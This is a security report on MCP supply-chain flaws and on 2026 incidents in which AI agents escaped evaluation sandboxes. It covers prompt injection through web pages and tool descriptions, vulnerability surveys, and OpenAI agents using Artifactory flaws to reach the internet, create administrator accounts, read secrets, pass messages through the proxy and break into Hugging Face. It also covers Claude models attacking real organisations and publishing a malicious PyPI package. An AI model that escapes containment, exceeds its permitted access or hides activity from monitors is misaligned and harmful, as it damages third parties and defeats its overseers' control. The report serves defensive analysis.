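In April 2026, OX Security announced what it considered a much larger flaw. The official MCP kits contain a function that starts a local server from a command. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the function returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this an architectural flaw that developers inherit when they build on the kits, whichever programming language they use.

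OX's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 disclosures. Many of the products let users add an MCP server on a settings page and passed whatever they typed to the kit. On a shared service, this let a user, and sometimes a stranger, run commands on the company's machine. DocsGPT and Letta offered only network servers on their settings pages, but the software behind the pages still accepted local commands. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could make the agent add a server to its configuration, and the editor then ran the command without asking the user.

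OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- Run only servers that a fixed manifest describes.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before the kit accepts commands that vary.
- Make marketplaces verify who published a server.

Anthropic declined them all. OX says that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and a secure default, and held developers responsible for checking the input. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that only the word "expected" is on record from Anthropic, and that the rest is OX's description.

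There is a good case for Anthropic's position. The function is meant to start a program that the developer names, and standard programming languages have similar functions. When an application passes untrusted text to one of those, the CVE is assigned to the application. On a personal computer, the user who adds a server could run the same command in a terminal. ARMO, another security company, argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behaviour was by design, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks), and the protocol's supporters value its flexibility. GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so developers can use MCP safely.

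OX's best argument is that so many unrelated teams made the same mistake. A programmer who calls a function for connecting to a tool server may not realise that it will run any command, and the kit included no warning. Anthropic could add a warning in one place. Otherwise, each product's developers have to find and fix the problem themselves, and some will do it badly. Flowise's developers had recognised the danger and let their agent-building tool run only a few programs, but OX got past the filter because some of those programs could run others.

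That bypass also counts against OX's proposal to block high-risk programs in the kit. Many local servers start through the same general-purpose programs that Flowise allowed, so blocking those programs would break ordinary servers, and allowing them would leave the same hole. A "dangerous mode" would probably have helped DocsGPT and Letta, whose developers may not have known that strangers could reach the function. It would have done less for products that deliberately let users define their own servers, because they would have had to switch it on and would have remained vulnerable unless the developers then checked the input. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the mode as a single setting in the code, so it seems worth adding even for a modest benefit.

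The headline figures of 150 million downloads and 200,000 vulnerable servers deserve caution. Patch Day Alert notes that nobody has verified the download total and that automated systems inflate such counts. More important, most programs that contain the kit never let outsiders choose a command. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite also considers the technical finding narrower than the headline.

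By the time of the dispute, Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, as Tom's Hardware reported, so the decision was no longer formally Anthropic's alone. The July 2026 version strengthened the login process for network servers but still didn't extend it to local servers. The project's guidance does require hosts with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and ask for approval. Anthropic also changed its security guidance after the report to recommend caution with local servers, according to SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

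### Which products are "unpatched"

The table combines the status list in OX Security's announcement, as of August 2026, with the company's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*. "Reported" means OX had told the developers about the flaw and listed no fix.

| Product | CVE | Who could run commands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered | Fixed |
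| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Anyone who could reach the server | Fixed |
| Letta | None | A logged-in user | Fixed on Letta's own site; all downloadable versions listed as affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Anyone who could define a task | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A website the user visited | Reported |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach the server | Reported |
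| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach the server | Reported |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach the server | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Anyone who could reach the server | Reported |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of a page the agent read | Reported |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | A logged-in user | Affected up to 4.10.0 |
| Langflow | None | Anyone who could reach the server | All versions listed as affected |

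SecurityWeek wrote that vendors had patched more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities, but OX's status list marks only three of its ten CVEs as patched. SecurityWeek's figure may be the number of CVEs issued. Langflow took 66 days, from 11 January to 18 March 2026, to acknowledge the report directly.

OX also names 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its report, including the official MCP kits, LangChain's adapters, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some replied that their product is supposed to let users run code. Others said they only supply the connection, or that the commands run inside a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

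"Unpatched" means different things for these products. Agent Zero had a CVE number but no listed fix, so its users were waiting for one. The official kits will not get a fix as long as their maintainers see nothing to repair. Their unpatched share is 100% if OX is right and meaningless if the maintainers are, and there is no release from which to start counting days. A scanner that looks for LiteLLM's CVE would pass LiteLLM 1.83.7, while one that followed OX's view of the kits might still flag the component inside.

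Whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability in a coding tool depends on how much protection user approval gives. OX found that a malicious server could be added to the configuration of Cursor, Claude Code and other tools, but these tools asked the user at least once first, so their makers did not count it as a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it does. Windsurf did not ask for approval, and was the only one of these tools to get a CVE number.

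Knowing who can add a server to a product is more useful to an operator than knowing whether the product has a patch. If outsiders can add one, the product needs a fixed list of allowed commands or a sandbox, however the vendor classifies the problem.

### Old flaws with a new source of input

Most of these flaws belong to classes that are much older than MCP. The two inspectors lacked authentication, mcp-remote allowed command injection, and the Git server had path traversal and a flaw closely related to command injection. Cursor made the familiar mistake of checking something once and then using a changed version of it. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI found much the same when it classified the threats to MCP in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). Its categories include improper authentication, missing access control and poor input checks, which would fit almost any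 web service. The obvious exception is the failure to distinguish input from instructions.

A malicious tool server can also exploit server-side request forgery (SSRF), the class of flaw that can turn a package proxy into a route to the internet. During login, the client fetches addresses that the server supplies, and these can point inside the client's own network. *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private addresses and sending these requests through a filtering proxy.

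Agents have changed who can supply a tool's input. A programmer who types a Git command chooses its arguments and has little reason to attack their own machine. When an agent uses the Git server, the model writes the arguments after reading material that strangers may have written. Someone who writes a README file that an agent reads can now exploit a missing check that once affected only a careless user. A severity score that assumes the attacker needs an account or local access can therefore be too low for software that agents use.

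Established security fixes still work on tool servers. A server that confines its tools to one folder is safe from path traversal whether the bad path came from a person, a model or a hostile web page. Developers could fix all of the Git server's flaws without solving prompt injection.

"None known" again describes the position when each flaw became public.

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | Advisory | Known exploitation |
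|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | By 6 June 2025 | By 13 June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | None known |
| mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514 | Not given | By 9 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | None known |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None known |
| mcp-server-git, three flaws | June and July 2025 | One in September 2025, all by 18 December 2025 | By January 2026 | None known |
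| MCPJam Inspector, CVE-2026-23744 | By 15 January 2026 | By 16 January 2026 | 16 January 2026 | Public demonstration; no known attack |
| Langflow, local commands | 11 January 2026 | None listed | April 2026, by OX | Researchers' own tests |
| Official MCP kits, local commands | Not given | Declined | April 2026, by OX | Researchers' own tests |

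## Counting flaws across thousands of tool servers, 2025 to November 2026

OX Security estimated that 200,000 tool servers were vulnerable. Other published figures imply that anywhere from about 1% to 60% of MCP servers are vulnerable. Most of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a server and as a flaw.

### What the CVE catalogue contains

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE catalogue for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108. They then asked three questions about each record:

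- Does "MCP" mean the Model Context Protocol? The same letters turn up in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare. For 72 records the answer was no.
- Is the flaw in a particular MCP product, or does the record only mention MCP in passing? This removed 8 more.
- Is the record complete and confirmed? Another 4 failed, which left 24.

Keyword counts such as the widely quoted "30 CVEs in 60 days" are higher because they omit some or all of this checking. Only eleven of the 24 flaws were in servers, while eight were in clients and five in the kits that developers build on.

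But 24 is almost certainly too low. Although He and colleagues write that their filter kept every known high-severity case, the list omits the flaws in MCP Inspector, mcp-remote and Cursor, which were among the most widely reported of 2025. If you sort CVE numbers as text from highest to lowest, every 2025 entry on the list comes before all three missing ones, so the search may have returned only the first part of a longer list.

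Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ran a similar search of the National Vulnerability Database for "MCP", also in February 2026, and got 116 records. They judged 35 of these to be flaws in open-source MCP servers, about three times as many as the other team's eleven. They also read the public issue pages of 100 popular servers and found 18 more flaws that the database did not list, about a third of their final total of 53.

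### Scanning source code

Code scanners can find flaws that nobody has reported, but they also make mistakes. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran SonarQube, a general code checker, on open-source servers and found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The abstract gives the sample as 1,899 servers, and later papers repeat that number, but the team had excluded repositories with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) correctly gives the remaining number as 583, and the 7.2% is 42 of those.

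SonarQube probably missed many flaws. The most common problem it found was passwords and keys left in the code, and none of its eight categories was command injection, which accounts for 27 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected.

A later scan, reported in *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), was much larger and had a measured error rate. Kraishan downloaded the official MCP registry in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers, and source code was available for 14,353. A scanner searched this code for 31 text patterns that suggest a risk. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. Precision, the share of findings that are real, varied greatly between types of risk, so Kraishan corrected the results for each type separately.

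| Risk | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests (SSRF) | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Passing a caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Poor handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
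| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Any high-severity risk | 11.14% | | about 7.6% |

The first row dominates the total. It covers code that accepts connections from any network, accepts requests from any website or switches authentication off. These settings are often template defaults, and a server that uses them may be safe behind a firewall. The 7.6% is therefore the share of servers with risky code, and the share open to attack may be lower.

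The scanner also missed real problems in two of the 120 files (1.7%) that Kraishan read after it had marked them clean. The scan covered about 249,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in roughly 4,000 others, compared with 4,719 findings in the whole study. Two files are too few for a firm estimate, but the corrected shares could be well below the true ones.

AI scanners also make mistakes. For *Hunt Them All*, the security company TrendAI used an agent running on Google's Gemini to search more than 19,000 repositories. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and just over 15,000 remained after a second pass to remove obvious errors. TrendAI gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, which accepted 438. People then confirmed 93 of those, or about 4% of the sample. The most common error was ignoring context, for example by reporting that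 an attacker could change a database through a server that already let its users do so.

TrendAI estimated that about 770 repositories, or 4%, were vulnerable, but it got this figure by applying a rate per reported flaw to repositories. Applying the same rate to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 real flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories because some have several flaws. The Claude agent may also have thrown out real flaws. TrendAI says it may have missed up to 40%, which would raise my figure of 610 to about 1,000.

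TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* matched the company's findings to 9,695 servers in public directories. Of these, 5,832 (60%) had a security issue. TrendAI excluded the 3,573 whose only issue was a lack of authentication, leaving 2,259 (23%). The paper describes the remaining issues as confirmed, but the earlier study had confirmed only 93 flaws by hand. Unless TrendAI did far more checking in between, many of the 2,259 are probably false alarms.

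The lowest rate comes from *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which covers 67,057 servers from several registries in mid-2025. According to Kraishan, it identified 833 of them, or 1.2%, as vulnerable. The study focused on misleading names and registry information, so it would not have found most coding errors.

At the other extreme, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports 27,123 findings in 10,121 servers. Its scanner also looks for tools that become dangerous in combination, such as one that writes a file and another that executes it. The researchers confirmed 124 of 150 sampled findings in a sandbox, a far better rate than TrendAI's. A sandbox test shows that a behaviour is possible, but people can still disagree about whether it is a flaw. One confirmed finding, in a widely used browser-automation server, was initially deemed out of scope, but a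 later patch fixed the same behaviour.

### Testing servers that are online

Source code doesn't show how a running server is configured. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one MCP's opening message. They counted 7,973 as live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one mistake.

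Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication. Another 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, the standard login process that MCP's authorization rules build on. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

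The team also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested. It could not test the rest of the 2,428, mainly because it needed servers that let new clients register automatically, and many of the others blocked access or failed to respond.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and called the servers' tools to see how they behaved. The study's figure of "over 21,000" servers is a May 2026 estimate from Censys, a company that scans the internet. Padilla's own searches in July found up to 4,110 candidate addresses at a time and confirmed 640 different servers over four runs. Padilla tested 414 of them and, after checking the results by hand, wrote advisories for 68 vulnerabilities.

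The most quoted result is that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but they may use a token or key instead. Only one run recorded whether servers required any credential, and 106 of its 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without one. In Zhou and colleagues' figures, the share without OAuth is about 70%. Padilla's figure is probably higher because the tests left out servers that rejected requests without a login, as working OAuth servers normally do.

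Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July (41.6%) were missing by 24 July. Some were temporary copies that developers had put online for testing. Others may only have been slow or offline when the second scan reached them. The number of confirmed servers had risen from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July, while the number of candidates rose by only 13%. This suggests that the scan detected servers unevenly, so the true rate of disappearance may be lower.

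Estimates of tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, depend heavily on the detector. Hasan, Li and colleagues reported it in 4 of the 73 servers they managed to scan for it (5.5%). Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of 414 (11%), using a broader definition that included tools whose descriptions changed during a session. Kraishan found none in 14,353. The patterns in that scan would miss disguised instructions, but the result suggests that obvious tool poisoning is rare in the official registry.

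### One count of flaws, four rates

Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities can produce very different rates. The table assumes that each was in a different server.

| Servers in the denominator | Number | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in the official registry, August 2026 | 21,643 | 0.3% |
| Reachable, by Censys's estimate, May 2026 | about 21,000 | 0.3% |
| Confirmed by Padilla, July 2026 | 640 | 10.6% |
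| Audited by Padilla, July 2026 | 414 | 16.4% |

The first rate makes little sense because the registered servers and the reachable ones are different groups that happen to be about the same size. Only 36% of the registry's version records give a network address. Many of the rest are for programs that run on a user's own machine, where Padilla could not test them. The second rate counts more than 20,000 untested servers as safe, and the third does the same for 226.

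Only the 16.4% figure divides the number of flaws by the number of servers tested for them. It is an upper limit on the share of those servers that were flawed, since one server may have had several flaws. It does not apply to all MCP servers, because the tests covered only those that were online in July and responded to an unknown client.

### Servers that change under the same name

A scan describes a server on one day, and many servers soon change. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers with more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same.

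Many silent changes are probably harmless, since rewording a description counts as one. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry also doesn't record what each tool does, so its data can't show whether a tool's behaviour has changed. Cursor asks for approval after every configuration change, but that doesn't solve this problem, because a server can change its tools while its address in the configuration stays the same.

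Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless maintenance. A server's number of stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings. TrendAI likewise found little difference between popular and obscure servers, or between those with and without a directory's "verified" badge.

### How long fixes take

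None of these studies gives a good measure of how long flaws take to fix. In the study by He and colleagues, 20 of the 24 records gave only the year of disclosure, so they could not calculate it. Hasan, Li and colleagues report a median of 5.6 days, but that is for closing GitHub issues of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with security.

Padilla reported the 68 vulnerabilities privately and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. By the time of the paper, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo. Most of the maintainers were individuals, and many had no security contact. Some fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned the code while the server stayed online. Padilla plans to publish response rates and repair times later.

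Shi and colleagues provide the best available figure for how long fixes take. They counted 41 flaws that maintainers had fixed in the source code, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. Another 12 were still unfixed when the study ended and had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Including those 12 raises the average wait to about 50 days, which is a minimum because they still had no fix. Four of the 41 fixes did not stop the attack.

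These averages exclude any time a maintainer spent on a private report, and the study gives no medians. The 37.3 days also end when the source code is fixed, not when the fix is released.

### When nobody is left to install the patch

Abandoned servers make the average repair time misleading. Suppose ten servers have the same flaw. Two maintainers fix it in five days, and the other eight have moved on to other projects. The average repair time is five days, but eight of the ten servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

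Such servers are probably common. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that more than half of the projects in six online marketplaces were invalid or of little value, and warned about a long tail of outdated servers. In the official registry, 2,548 entries pointed to source code that was no longer there. A user may still have a copy of one of these servers but have no obvious place to get a fix.

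*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) offers a partial remedy by treating a flaw with no recorded patch as still open and counting the days up to the date of the calculation. This keeps abandoned software in the figures, although a missing record does not prove that there was no patch.

Short-lived servers pose a different problem because they can disappear without anyone fixing them. Padilla rated 41 servers as critical on 21 July, and 9 of them had gone three days later. Assuming the other 32 had not changed, the unpatched share was 78% if the 9 count as repaired and 100% if they are left out. The same faulty code could also reappear at a new address, where a scanner would count it as a new server. For such servers, counting the vulnerable copies online on a given day would be more useful than measuring the days to a patch, but no study has yet done this.

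## Flaws in evaluation infrastructure come to light, May to August 2026

Many tool servers have nobody to maintain them, but agents also got through one that had a commercial vendor and a security team. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used the company's Artifactory server to leave their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

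Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour in a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They were studying the agents, so the account of what happened to the servers comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

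### What the server was for

OpenAI's research environment gave each training or test run its own container. An agent could typically use a shell, Python and a package installer, and separate controls limited its network access. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, and others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

The containers got packages through a proxy, an Artifactory server that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI intended the proxy to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable.

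The agents' shared login was meant for downloading packages, but its permissions also let them store files on the server. They had started doing this by 20 April and did not need to exploit a flaw in Artifactory to do it.

The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack used ExploitGym, a capability evaluation that measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. Without them, OpenAI relied heavily on the sandbox and its supporting services to contain the agents.

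### From first access to public attribution

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory for the first time |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the server through a different flaw |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the test continues |
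| 4 July | The server fails under the agents' activity |
| 5 July | Responders find the intrusion and take the server offline |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server goes online; OpenAI reports the administrator flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through other flaws |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
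| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The alert that stopped the tests came 54 days after agents first escaped the test environment and 11 days after they escaped the rebuilt one.

At Hugging Face, agents downloaded four private code repositories and ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, agents also gained full control of a cluster at OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or products.

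### Why the July repair did not hold

On 5 July, responders investigating a crashed server found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the faulty function and restricted the requests that agents could make. The repair seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. Just under 47 hours after the server went online, agents reached a public website.

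The flaw that OpenAI had reported to JFrog let an ordinary account become an administrator. Agents had been getting out through server-side request forgery (SSRF) for a month before they used that flaw. The rebuilt server still had to fetch packages from the internet, so any remaining SSRF flaw could let agents out again. Restricting particular kinds of request is also difficult because there are so many package formats, and agents need only one overlooked route to get out.

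According to OpenAI's event table, agents used parts of the rebuilt server without logging in. OpenAI doesn't say whether a setting or a flaw allowed this. Workloads that had lost their shared login still needed packages, so somebody may have turned on anonymous access.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to access for packages.

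Agents kept finding flaws in the server. On 9 July they also poisoned its cache, so that a request for a trusted test image could have returned an image they had made. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July they regained administrator access by exploiting unsafe deserialisation in the code that handles Ruby packages. JFrog had disclosed a deserialisation flaw in Artifactory in 2022 and a cache-poisoning flaw in 2024, but the fixes left other flaws of both kinds in the product.

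On 19 July, agents running on a different model gained administrator access without needing a new flaw, by using signing material that the earlier intruders had left in the server's cache. OpenAI did not yet know that the signing key had been stolen. Patching Artifactory would not have invalidated the key, which also had to be replaced, as with the key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke.

The same day, agents took over the machine running Artifactory by exploiting a Linux flaw that was already public (CVE-2026-53362). OpenAI could have found this flaw by checking its software against the CVE catalogue. OpenAI doesn't say when a patch became available, so outsiders can't tell how overdue the update was.

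JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the repair as a success, saying that OpenAI had a "fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". It does not specify which event it means. If it means the outage, the server was protected only against the flaws OpenAI knew about, and agents soon got out again.

JFrog also says that OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities "immediately". That is fair for the administrator flaw, which OpenAI reported a day after responders found the intrusion. It is hard to justify for the SSRF flaw, which agents first used on 26 May. OpenAI mentions only the administrator flaw in its account of the 6 July report, which came 41 days after that first use. A measure of the time from report to fix would exclude those 41 days.

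### Warnings that did not reach the right people

An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around 26 May, when it observed an agent communicating with others through Artifactory, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of this channel or its significance. They therefore treated the outage as a break-in on one server and allowed the evaluations to restart without establishing how agents had been reaching the internet.

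The alert on 27 June was a better chance to intervene. A monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, although agents had become administrators of the Artifactory server the day before.

The agents were supposed to attack the test's own targets, which did not include Artifactory. Traffic that looked like an attack may not have seemed alarming, though, because the test involved attacking computers.

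OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

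OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which fits the dates better.

### Corrections to the early accounts

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

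In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a single unknown flaw in the package proxy and said that agents had then moved through the research environment until they found a machine with internet access. The August report describes several flaws and identifies Artifactory itself as the main way out. It also says that the agents' attacks on OpenAI's other systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

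The August version is preferable because it draws on another month of investigation and includes a dated list of events. It also changes what other operators should check. Based on the July version, they might look for a badly placed machine with internet access, but in the August version the package proxy alone is enough to create the risk.

Several smaller points in the early coverage also need correcting:

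- OpenAI first called the more capable of its two models "pre-release", then said on 28 July that it was an internal prototype never intended for release. A pre-release model had escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub in a separate incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found it unclear how OpenAI's account fitted with Hugging Face's statement that the attack began with a malicious dataset. The August report reconciles them. Agents found users' credentials exposed online, which gave them the access they needed to upload files, and then attacked through a dataset.
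- About 700 agents took part in the attack, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
- Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the repair and the report to JFrog under 4 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. The technical report dates the outage to 4 July, the repair to 5 and 6 July, and the report to JFrog to 6 July.

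METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Early accounts had also described the attack as an attempt to steal those answers.

### What OpenAI changed and what it costs

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. This closed the route, but agents can no longer fetch a package from Artifactory when they find they need it, so someone has to install packages in advance or provide a safer replacement. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this affected.

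Removing the server could also recreate one of the original problems, which was that some tasks were impossible to complete. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to get out of the sandbox through Artifactory. A stricter sandbox will produce more impossible tasks like this unless somebody checks that each task can still be completed.

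OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This should make it harder for an agent to take over the host, but OpenAI has to run a separate kernel for each sandbox and move existing work to the new system. A virtual machine alone would not have prevented the incident, because an agent that controlled one on 9 July still had to use Artifactory to get out. PwnEscape later showed that the boundary between a virtual machine and its host can also fail.

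Two independent layers now limit network access, one at the sandbox and the other across the whole cluster, so an agent that defeats one should still face the other. High-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, which may be out of date. Other research can get live web pages if OpenAI approves the particular case.

The fourth change is continuous automated testing, in which OpenAI's own models look for weaknesses in the research environment. A server's software and settings keep changing after launch, which can introduce weaknesses that a test before launch would miss. Running the tests takes computing power, and engineers have to fix any weaknesses found. In August, OpenAI's existing security teams were still doing the first assessments, and the company had not finished building the continuous version.

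OpenAI has published few figures for the resources that individual changes require. The main exception is its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run models wherever the monitoring applies.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Many workloads for its next model, Astra, had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environment. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The investigation alone probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI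 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### Anthropic's sandboxes had an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds such tests.

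The cause was a configuration error. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models did not need to exploit a flaw to leave the test environment, but they did exploit weaknesses in the organisations they attacked, such as poor passwords.

In a later assessment, Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, and gives the same cause for all four. It also revises its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it does not change its explanation for the open connection.

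A tester could have caught the error simply by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment, because the page would have loaded. The same check would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the sandbox blocked direct connections and the way out ran through Artifactory, a permitted service. To find that route, a tester would have had to attack Artifactory itself.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a fictional company instructed new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. This resembles Birsan's dependency confusion attack.

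The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems.

A cooldown would not have helped, because a malware scanner has to install new packages promptly. It needs to run them in a sandbox with no valuable credentials. Anthropic believes the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

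Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer than OpenAI's. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. The January incident was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

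Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every test that the sandbox has no unintended connection. It also wants the model being tested to try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Such a trial might have uncovered a problem like OpenAI's if it had included the package server.

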